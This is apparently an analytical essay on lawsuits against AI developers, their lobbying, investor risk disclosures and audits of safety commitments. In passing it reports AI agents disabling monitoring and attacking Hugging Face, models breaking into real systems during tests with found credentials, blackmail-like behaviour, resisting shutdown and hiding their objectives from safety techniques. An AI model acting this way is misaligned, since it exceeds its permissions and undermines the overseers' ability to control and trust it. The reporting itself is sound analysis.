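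The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that they call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

Unlike Bonta, the groups can sue under this law only if the practice cost them money or property, a condition that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this condition if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission, so the nonprofits could plausibly qualify. They must also persuade a judge to decide whether a whole industry may continue, a question that many judges would leave to legislators.

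Warnings by executives are good evidence that a company knew of a danger, which helps a plaintiff who alleges nuisance or unfairness. They are much less useful for proving deception, because a company can't easily hide a risk that its chief executive discusses on television. In its lawsuit, Florida accuses OpenAI of concealing ChatGPT's dangers but also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".

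Florida can partly answer this problem by distinguishing the audiences and the risks. Altman was speaking about the distant effects of a technology, whereas a parent reading OpenAI's page on family safety wants to know whether a child can safely use the chatbot now. A company could be candid about the risk of extinction and still mislead parents about the risks of a child using its chatbot for homework. That argument supports Florida's consumer claims, but it weakens the motion, which used warnings about future AI to justify restricting the company today.

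The nonprofits' suit has less tension, because its main charge is that the companies are knowingly doing something dangerous. But if executives' warnings prove that charge, those who spoke most openly have supplied the best evidence against their companies, and a company whose leaders had dismissed the danger would be harder to sue on this charge.

Developers also face claims from people who want them to go faster. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. The threat of such suits partly supports OpenAI's claim that it needs industry-wide rules. Companies that slow down because a law requires it are much safer from antitrust claims than companies that privately agree to slow down.

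### More truthful or only vaguer

Under deception law, a company can be liable for a specific false statement but usually not for a vague one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an AI company to replace "we monitor every training run" with "we take monitoring seriously", which would be nearly impossible to disprove but would give the public no information about what the company does.

Earlier cases suggest that companies do say less after such lawsuits, at least for a while. After the ruling in Kasky's favour, Nike stopped publishing its corporate responsibility reports. In 2016, Uber settled a suit by two California district attorneys and agreed to stop advertising the "safest ride on the road", but it did not replace that dubious claim with better information for customers.

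Both companies later disclosed far more. Nike settled with Kasky in 2003, and in 2005 it resumed its reports and named the factories that made its products. In a 2019 safety report, Uber disclosed nearly 6,000 reports of sexual assault on its American rides over two years. No court had ordered either company to publish these details. The lawsuits may have contributed, but so did years of pressure from campaigners, journalists and investors.

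OpenAI has not yet made its safety statements vaguer. On 18 November, two days after California sued, it published an account of frontier risk that gave the same kind of assurances about sandboxes and monitoring that Bonta had just called deceptive. This is modest evidence that the company believes the assurances are now true, since each time it repeats them it could commit another violation if they are false.

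The greater danger is to voluntary disclosures. California built part of its case on OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring. A company that never looked for such behaviour, or never published what it found, would have given the state less to quote. Bonta could reduce the incentive to avoid looking or publishing by seeking higher penalties for assurances that a company knew were false than for those it corrected itself. The judge could take the same approach, because courts in California must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was when they set a penalty.

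## What companies ask of lawmakers and regulators

A company must respond when a state sues it, but it chooses whether to write to the White House about what the law should be. Its letters to officials are therefore better evidence of which rules it wants than its court defences are. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous it thinks its products are, because lobbyists ask for what a particular audience might grant. Comparing companies that wrote to the same officials at the same time reduces this problem.

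### The March 2025 submissions

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for advice on an AI Action Plan. That month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, so the companies knew what kind of advice the administration would welcome.

The table compares the requests in submissions by OpenAI (2025), Google (*Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology*, 2025) and Anthropic (2025). Preemption means that federal law displaces state law.

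| Question | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | For companies that join a voluntary federal scheme, of state rules on frontier model security | Of state laws on frontier models, plus a national approach to privacy | Not among its main topics |
| Liability | "Liability protections" for companies that take part | None for developers when customers or users misuse a model | Not among its main topics |
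| Testing | "Purely voluntary" work with federal agencies | Voluntary federal evaluations that other countries would accept | Mandatory if evidence shows critical national security risks |
| Disclosure | Strong protection for what companies tell the government | Model cards and technical reports, but no trade secrets | Channels for sharing threat intelligence with the government |
| Copyright | Protect fair use, partly for national security | Keep fair use and text-mining exceptions | Not among its main topics |

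*Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* mainly covered testing, export controls, security at AI labs, energy, government use of AI and economic effects.

Meta mostly defended releasing models that anyone can download. It also warned that differing state rules would raise costs, and it wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Microsoft asked for access to government-funded data and supported laws against deepfake fraud.

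Anthropic told an administration that disliked talk of safety that AI developers, itself included, might have to face mandatory tests. It also volunteered that its newest model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. OpenAI and Google asked the same administration for voluntary arrangements, so the audience alone does not explain the difference. But Anthropic already ran such tests, so a rule requiring them would have been less of a burden for it than for a competitor that did not run them.

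OpenAI's submission used the word "safety" three times, including once in the name of a government institute, though Platformer counted one use there and one in Google's. Word counts are a poor measure of how much a submission addresses safety. Anthropic discussed biological weapons at length in the language of national security, and Google asked the government to research "safety benchmarks and mitigations".

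### What companies ask for through their trade groups

Anthropic's own letter reveals little about what the company wanted on copyright, but Anthropic belonged to AI Progress, a lobbying group whose members also included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AI Progress (2025) urged policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use and to reject any compulsory licensing scheme. It also asked them to prohibit governments from forcing companies to disclose datasets, source code or algorithms.

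Trade groups write requests that are compromises among their members, so Anthropic may not have agreed with every line of this one. It still benefited from the request without signing it alone.

The same caution applies to groups that make their members look more careful. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which had the same five companies and Amazon as members, told the White House that AI's benefits depended on managing risks to national security and public safety, and asked for more public investment in the science of testing. Someone who read only OpenAI's own submission would underestimate how much safety work the company was willing to support.

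### Fair use as a national security need

OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted material regardless of the law. It wrote that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer called it absurd to suggest that paying for licences would mean losing the race immediately. The criticism is fair. Licences would raise costs, perhaps by a lot for small companies, but OpenAI did not estimate how much they would slow anyone down.

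Lawmakers are a suitable audience for the national security argument, since national security is not one of the four factors judges consider in a fair use case. In its letter, OpenAI also asked the government to follow "ongoing litigation" and weigh in where important principles were at stake. Government lawyers later supported OpenAI's fair use defence against *The New York Times*, though that doesn't prove the letter persuaded them.

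The White House did not give the companies everything they wanted. Its March 2026 legislative framework left fair use to the courts, according to Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026). In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still complaining that American developers were at a disadvantage in training data, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

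### Testing in exchange for preemption

OpenAI proposed to the government that companies voluntarily let federal experts examine their models in exchange for exemption from state rules such as SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that part of the incentive "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025).

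*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) points out that OpenAI and most of its main rivals had already volunteered for such testing under President Biden. OpenAI was therefore seeking a concession in exchange for testing it had already agreed to do with nothing in return. The 2023 White House commitments were also meant to last until regulation replaced them, whereas OpenAI now wanted Congress to stop states from regulating frontier model security and create a voluntary scheme instead.

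OpenAI could reply that a company can drop a voluntary promise at any time, and that a reward would keep companies in the scheme and attract start-ups that have made no such promises. That is a reasonable case for some reward, but it doesn't explain why the reward should include protection from liability.

Google proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be liable for that step. It argued that a developer often has "little to no visibility or control" over what a business customer does with its model. This makes sense when a hospital builds its own tool on Gemini. In the Gavalas case, however, Google ran the Gemini app itself and decided when the app would refuse a request. Google's principle would seem to make it responsible for those decisions, yet it told the court that nobody can sue over them. Google could call Gavalas's conversations misuse,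 which its submission excluded, but his father's claim is about what Gemini wrote to Gavalas.

### OpenAI from licensing to voluntary rules and part of the way back

In his May 2023 Senate testimony, reproduced by Digital Watch, Sam Altman called regulation "essential". He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. He also wanted internal and external testing before release.

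OpenAI was already less supportive of some actual legislation. *TIME* reported a month later that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the draft AI Act, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. This was compatible with Altman's testimony, because his threshold might well have exempted GPT-3. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and said that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government.

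By March 2025, OpenAI wanted the federal rules to be voluntary too. Altman returned to the Senate that May and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) contrasts this with 2023, when Altman proposed a federal agency to license and audit models and mentioned safety dozens of times.

| Date | What OpenAI or Altman asked for |
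|---|---|
| May 2023 | Possible licences for the most capable models, with testing before release |
| August 2024 | Federal rules instead of California's SB 1047 |
| March 2025 | A voluntary federal scheme, with preemption of state rules |
| April 2026 | An Illinois law limiting liability for catastrophes |
| July 2026 | Government tools for slowing AI development in an emergency |

The reversal between 2023 and 2025 broke no promise, since Altman had only given advice, and a company may change its mind. OpenAI's stated reason was competition from China, and its submission cited the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model came out in January 2025. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 five months before R1 appeared. The company also didn't argue that its models had become less dangerous, and a month after the submission it published a new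 version of its Preparedness Framework.

Both positions suited OpenAI commercially. In 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, licences would have burdened smaller competitors more than it. Once others had caught up, it had more to gain from lighter rules. Both positions also suited their audiences, since senators were worried about ChatGPT in 2023 and the administration wanted fewer rules in 2025.

OpenAI has since partly returned to its earlier position. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman discussed with the White House how the government could build tools to "pace" AI development. He wanted elected governments, not any one company, to control the tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. OpenAI later supported industry-wide rules in its essay "An Alien Mind" and in its reply to Florida's motion.

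This is closer to Altman's 2023 position than to OpenAI's 2025 position, but it is not licensing. A government may never use an emergency brake, whereas licensing requires a developer to get permission every time. The 2026 request is more believable than the earlier ones in one respect, because Altman made it to an administration that took office hostile to such controls.

### Two Illinois bills on AI catastrophes

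In spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported rival bills in Illinois. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, describes both.

OpenAI backed SB 3444. Under this bill, the developer of a frontier model would not be liable if the model caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, as long as the developer had not caused the disaster "intentionally or recklessly". This would include disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing this.

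Anthropic backed SB 3261, a bill that would require developers to publish public safety and child protection plans and would set up an incident reporting system. It would also make developers liable if their model caused a child's death, bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Neither bill had become law when Anthropic announced its opposition in April.

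Suppose a developer carelessly released a model that helped someone spread a disease. Under SB 3444, if 99 people fell seriously ill or died, they or their families could have sued for negligence. If 100 did, a developer that was careless but not reckless would have owed them nothing. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that for highly dangerous activities the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

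The best argument for some limit on liability is that no company could pay for a catastrophe, so unlimited liability would add little deterrence beyond bankruptcy and might scare off insurers and investors. Congress accepted similar reasoning in 1957 when it capped the nuclear industry's liability. But that cap was part of a system of compulsory licences and financial protection for victims, and reactor operators now contribute to a shared compensation fund. Publishing a plan that nobody can enforce is a much weaker condition for a similar benefit.

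Anthropic's position also suited its interests. It already published safety plans, and because it requires users of its consumer chatbot to be adults, liability for harm to children would probably cost it much less than it would cost OpenAI, which allows teenagers to use ChatGPT. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is better evidence of sincerity, because the bill's liability shield would have protected Anthropic too.

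### How a liability shield fits the defences in court

OpenAI's lawyers argue in the Tumbler Ridge cases that existing law gives the company no duty to warn. OpenAI could expect to win such arguments and still want legal protection in case it loses. The Illinois bill would not have helped it in the Tumbler Ridge or Raine cases, since far fewer than 100 people were hurt in each.

The two positions are therefore compatible, and both would reduce what OpenAI owes to people its models harm. Judges who decline to create a new duty often say that the legislature should decide, but the injured person may then find the defendant asking the legislature for immunity.

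Liability shields of this kind could also cover smaller cases. The White House's March 2026 framework advises against state laws that would hold developers liable when someone else uses their models to break the law (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*). Google had asked for much the same a year earlier. A shooting is an unlawful act by a third party, so a law that followed this advice could block future suits like those over Tumbler Ridge. Plaintiffs would probably reply that they are suing over the chatbot's design, not the killer's use of it.

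### California, New York and Europe

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before California's legislature passed it, but OpenAI did not. In an August letter that did not name SB 53, OpenAI's Lehane had urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

By April 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson was citing the company's work with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties for violating them. That description is generous about California, where OpenAI had earlier sent a letter asking for a way around the state's requirements. The claim and the letter differ in emphasis but don't necessarily contradict each other, since a company may try to narrow a bill and then accept the result.

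OpenAI also used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from Encode, a small advocacy group that had campaigned for California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that the subpoena sought his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask about its funding. But messages about SB 53 had little to do with Musk's donations, and OpenAI could have asked for less, as it could have when it requested the funeral guest list in the Raine case.

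New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it while asking for a federal law. Hochul had negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, so a company that complies with SB 53 has already done much of the work of complying with the RAISE Act. This weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for catastrophic risk. OpenAI had warned in March 2025 of 781 proposed state bills on AI, but most bills never pass.

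OpenAI signed Europe's whole code of practice four months after asking Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American companies. Signing was a practical way to comply with a binding law and does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had come to like it. Google also signed but warned that the rules might slow Europe's development. Meta refused to sign and complained of legal uncertainty, which was consistent with what it had told the White House.

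### Political spending

Political spending is better evidence than a letter of how much a company or its leaders care about a policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes what it sees as excessive state regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI supported the act at about the time the super PAC was campaigning against him. Brockman gave in his own name, so it would be unfair to attribute the campaign to the company, but legislators could hardly fail to see that sponsoring a similar law might draw well-funded opposition.

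Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own super PACs, including one for California's state elections. Anthropic's donation is decent evidence that it wants regulation, but it doesn't show why, because regulation could also slow its competitors.

Some donations may have little to do with policy. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that technology companies that had given heavily to President Trump were hurrying to donate to Democrats before the 2026 midterm elections, reportedly because they feared investigations.

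### The August 2026 warning about cyberattacks

In August 2026 dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks by AI. They wrote that hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure were at risk. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals, utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI.

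The watchdog group Public Citizen accused the companies of hypocrisy in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*. The group's policy director, JB Branch, argued that a threat serious enough for urgent government action is "serious enough to demand binding rules". He said the companies were paying lobbyists to weaken or block such rules.

The letter publicised a danger that its signatories had helped to create, but it also served the interests of some of them, who sell the defensive AI that they wanted governments to provide. Weeks earlier, in July, signatories Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also signed a more optimistic letter in favour of open-weight models. That letter, published by Microsoft (2026), presents wide access to AI as a source of opportunity and American leadership. The two letters are compatible, because open models can help defenders as well as attackers, but they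 differ in how much weight they give to AI's risks and benefits.

The best reply to Branch is that a company can, without hypocrisy, want strict rules but prefer one national law to fifty different state laws. A model is the same in every state, and federal agencies know far more than state governments about weapons and foreign hackers.

This reply works only for a company that asks for binding national rules, as Anthropic does. Dario Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" in July 2026, and a year earlier he publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic's response to the finished plan, again asked for transparency standards. Branch's charge is therefore unfair to Anthropic on this point, although the company's membership of AI Progress shows that it opposes some disclosure rules.

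Google is harder to classify. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division, proposed a federally overseen body that would test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become binding. OpenAI could not have used the reply in March 2025, when it wanted preemption backed only by a voluntary scheme. It can use the reply more credibly since Altman began asking for government power to slow development.

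Meta would have the hardest time presenting its opposition to state rules as a preference for federal oversight. It objected to differing state rules in 2025, but in June 2026 it was the only major American developer that had not agreed to voluntary federal reviews of its models, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). Zuckerberg does have a consistent view of safety, which is that wide access to AI protects people from control by a few companies and governments.

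## Risk disclosures to investors

A company that offers shares to the public must give investors a prospectus that lists the risks it faces. If it leaves out a serious danger and the shares fall when that danger becomes known, investors can sue. OpenAI and Google had no obligation to tell the White House how their models might cause harm.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, published its prospectus that May, and Anthropic published one on 26 October. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 8 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. It must make the document public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

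### Why companies warn so broadly

The SEC requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would probably be, so an improbable disaster can be material.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over a false statement or misleading omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can usually recover the difference between what they paid and what the shares are worth when they sue. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, covers 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. If investors paid $74 and the price fell to $50 because of a danger the company had hidden, damages could reach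 $24 a share, or about $19.8 billion, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53.

An extra warning has almost no downside by comparison, so lawyers add many. To discourage this, the SEC has since 2020 required companies to put generic risks at the end of the risk section under their own heading, and to add a short summary if that section is longer than 15 pages.

A 1995 law protects listed companies from lawsuits over their predictions if they include meaningful warnings. It covers the annual reports of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft, but not initial public offerings. Judges can still dismiss a suit over a prediction in a first prospectus if the company included specific warnings with it. A company going public therefore depends more on its risk factors than a listed company does.

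Neither protection helps a company that warns something could happen when it already has. In 2018 Alphabet discovered a flaw that had exposed data from its social network, Google+, but told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let a shareholder suit over those reports go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. In 2023 the same court let a similar suit against Facebook, now Meta, go ahead. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so.

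### What Anthropic tells investors

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors among the 335 in Anthropic's October prospectus, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's when it went public. Length is poor evidence of candour, though, because a long list can make the important warnings harder to find.

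Anthropic warns investors about loss of control in unusually direct terms. It says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a warning that misaligned models used inside the company could end up "operating outside of our intended controls". Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

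The company also reports that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It lists malware, phishing, attacks on infrastructure and possibly greater harm in biology as misuse risks. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

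Anthropic's IPO filing warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation however the courts rule. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that the filing also covers an open Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible liability for what AI agents do.

Commentators disagree about how candid these disclosures are. Mills calls the risk factors the wildest ever to appear in such a filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The warning is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25%.

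Securities law partly explains the mildness of these disclosures, because risk factors exist to warn investors that they may lose money. The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risks as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. Anthropic partly did so. It warns that its models might develop too fast for adequate safeguards, and lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation and business. But it also states the danger to humanity outright, which The State of AI had not predicted.

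### The freedom to change a safety policy

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic added a risk factor about its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and revised it four times between late February and July 2026.

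Describing a voluntary policy to investors gives it some legal weight, because they may be able to sue Anthropic if the description is misleading and they lose money. The company can still rewrite the policy's definition, but doing so shortly after telling investors that it was about to meet the existing one would attract attention. These disclosures give people injured by a model no right to sue unless they are also shareholders.

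Anthropic's shareholders will have little say over the policy, whether they want the company to drop its safeguards for faster growth or keep them for safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that an independent trust can generally elect a majority of the directors, while a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders, with the employees' support, can overrule the trust.

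The directors must "balance" shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its public benefit purpose, the responsible development of AI. This gives them more freedom in safety decisions than OpenAI's directors have under that company's agreement with California and Delaware.

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" in developing the most advanced models. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, however, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He adds that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Anthropic could sincerely hold both positions, because the slowdown it asked for would bind everyone, though the call and the plan differ in emphasis. The Next Web objects that Anthropic gives up nothing by publishing such a call, whereas going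 public adds pressure to grow every quarter. The prospectus is the better guide to what Anthropic will do if nobody agrees to a slowdown.

### SpaceX on Grok

SpaceX's warnings about AI mostly concern Grok's content. Grok has "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which use fewer safety filters and produce sexual images or crude replies. SpaceX told investors that such features carry "heightened risks" because they are "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings", as quoted in *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). It listed "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among the possible results.

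Regulators had begun to investigate by then. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters report that SpaceX cited an Irish inquiry into Grok's sexualised images as an example. It warned that inquiries could lead to the loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". The Alphabet and Facebook rulings encourage lawyers to include this kind of detail.

SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which might come from complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Under US accounting rules, a company makes such a provision when it considers a loss probable and can estimate the amount, so a provision is stronger evidence that the company expects a loss than a warning that one "could" happen. The total does not show how much SpaceX expected to lose over Grok.

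A shareholder group told the SEC in June that SpaceX's IPO filing left out the departure of xAI's co-founders after the takeover (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). The omission might matter to anyone judging whether xAI could still build competitive models. But newspapers had covered many of the departures, so a court might decide that investors already knew about them.

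Elon Musk told the jury in his case against OpenAI that AI might end up "killing us all", a few weeks before his company SpaceX published its prospectus. Mills writes that Anthropic, five months after the prospectus, became the first company in modern history to go to "existential extremes" in its risk disclosures. If Mills is right, SpaceX gave investors a milder account of the danger than Musk had given the jury.

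### What the established companies have said

Microsoft and Alphabet warned investors about AI years before ChatGPT existed. Microsoft wrote in its 2018 annual report that algorithms might be flawed and data biased, and a few months later Alphabet warned that AI could raise new ethical and legal problems. By early 2024, Alphabet was warning that unintended consequences of its AI tools might harm human rights, privacy or employment and lead to lawsuits. In its annual reports from the same period, Meta listed harmful content, inaccuracy and discrimination among the risks of generative AI.

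These passages are short and could describe almost any company that sells AI. This may be partly because AI was a small part of the established companies' business when they began writing them, whereas Anthropic sells little else. The 1995 law also protects the established companies' predictions, so they have less need to be specific.

### Investor warnings beside other statements

| Warning to investors | Statement elsewhere | Rating |
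|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: its models may advance faster than its safety measures | Its safety policy says it "cannot commit" to doing alone everything the industry should do | Compatible |
| Anthropic: its ability to measure alignment may decline | Its evidence in the Pentagon case implied that a customer's tests would find any flaws it had introduced | Different emphasis |
| SpaceX: Grok's modes may produce nonconsensual imagery | X announced in January 2026 that it had zero tolerance for nonconsensual nudity | Different emphasis |
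| Alphabet: its AI tools may lead to lawsuits | Google argued in the Gavalas case that nobody can sue over a "hazard" found in a chatbot's words | Compatible |

Anthropic's evidence in the Pentagon case was about deliberate sabotage by a supplier, and its warning to investors is about a model's hidden objectives, but a test that fails to detect one could easily fail to detect the other.

X's policy against nonconsensual images does not contradict SpaceX's warning, because X can forbid such images and still fail to prevent them. The problem is that the company kept offering modes with fewer filters after identifying them as a source of that risk.

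Google's position is consistent because a company can warn investors that it may be sued and could lose, and still argue in court that it should win.

### Whether boilerplate concedes anything

When plaintiffs quote these warnings, companies can answer that lawyers list every conceivable harm, so a risk factor does not show that anyone at the company expected that harm. One way to test this argument is to replace the company's name with a competitor's and see whether the passage is still true.

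Any rival could use Anthropic's sentence about existential risk unchanged in its own prospectus, because the sentence describes advanced AI in general. The same is true of Anthropic's warnings that safeguards may fail and key staff may leave, and of the passages from Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The companies' answer is mostly right about these passages.

Other passages describe what a company's own products have done. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also acknowledged that models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Another such passage describes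 SpaceX's loss of access to some markets.

Plaintiffs could cite these passages from the prospectus as evidence that a harm was foreseeable. If Claude broke into another company's network next year, Anthropic would struggle to argue that the intrusion was unforeseeable. A plaintiff claiming a design defect would still have to show what was wrong with the design, and usually that a safer one was available. The prospectus also wouldn't count for much as a warning to users, because few of them will read it.

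The date of a disclosure also limits its use as evidence. SpaceX's May 2026 warning is strong evidence of what the company knew about Grok from then on, but weaker evidence of what xAI knew when the images spread in late 2025.

Anthropic's disclosure of the four break-ins is weak evidence of its sincerity, because hiding them could have exposed any company to an enormous lawsuit. Anthropic had also published accounts of the incidents before it filed the prospectus. In its September assessment, it called the models' behaviour misaligned and reckless but found no attempt at concealment, which is compatible with its report in the prospectus of no evidence that the models tried to evade oversight.

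OpenAI's lawyers will find risk disclosures harder to draft, because in the Raine case they have pleaded that a suicidal teenager's use of ChatGPT was "unforeseeable". OpenAI will have to describe any lawsuits that are material to its business, and it would be risky to say nothing about vulnerable users. But if it warns investors about harm to those users, the defence would be almost useless for later deaths. The warning would not prove what OpenAI foresaw before Adam Raine died, so his parents would still need the company's records from that time.

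## Independent audits of whether safety commitments are kept

Lawsuits are a poor sample of how AI companies treat their promises, because people mostly sue when something has gone wrong. Several research groups have assessed companies more systematically by listing what a company should do, looking for evidence on each item and scoring the company. Their results provide a baseline for comparison with individual cases, though most of these results measure what companies publish.

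### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that made the commitments, 15 in 2023 and Apple in 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outside testers attack its models. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

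The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple did worst, with 13%.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure is impossible because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three available points, so the average could be no higher than 10 points out of 48, or 20.8%.

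Companies scored highest on watermarking and tracing AI-generated media, averaging 92%. But half of them make no audio or image models, and many of those companies received the points by default.

Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them. This figure overstates their reliability, because coders can agree by chance, as *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) explains. If both scorers had awarded points at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the items, so the actual scorers got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They disagreed partly because the commitments are so vague. The whole team then discussed the disputed items and settled them, which makes the final scores more reliable than the first round.

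### Grades for practice, openness and written policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than safety commitments. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. It used public material and a survey, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered but xAI did not. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, using their own judgment to weight the indicators. Anthropic ranked first with a C+.

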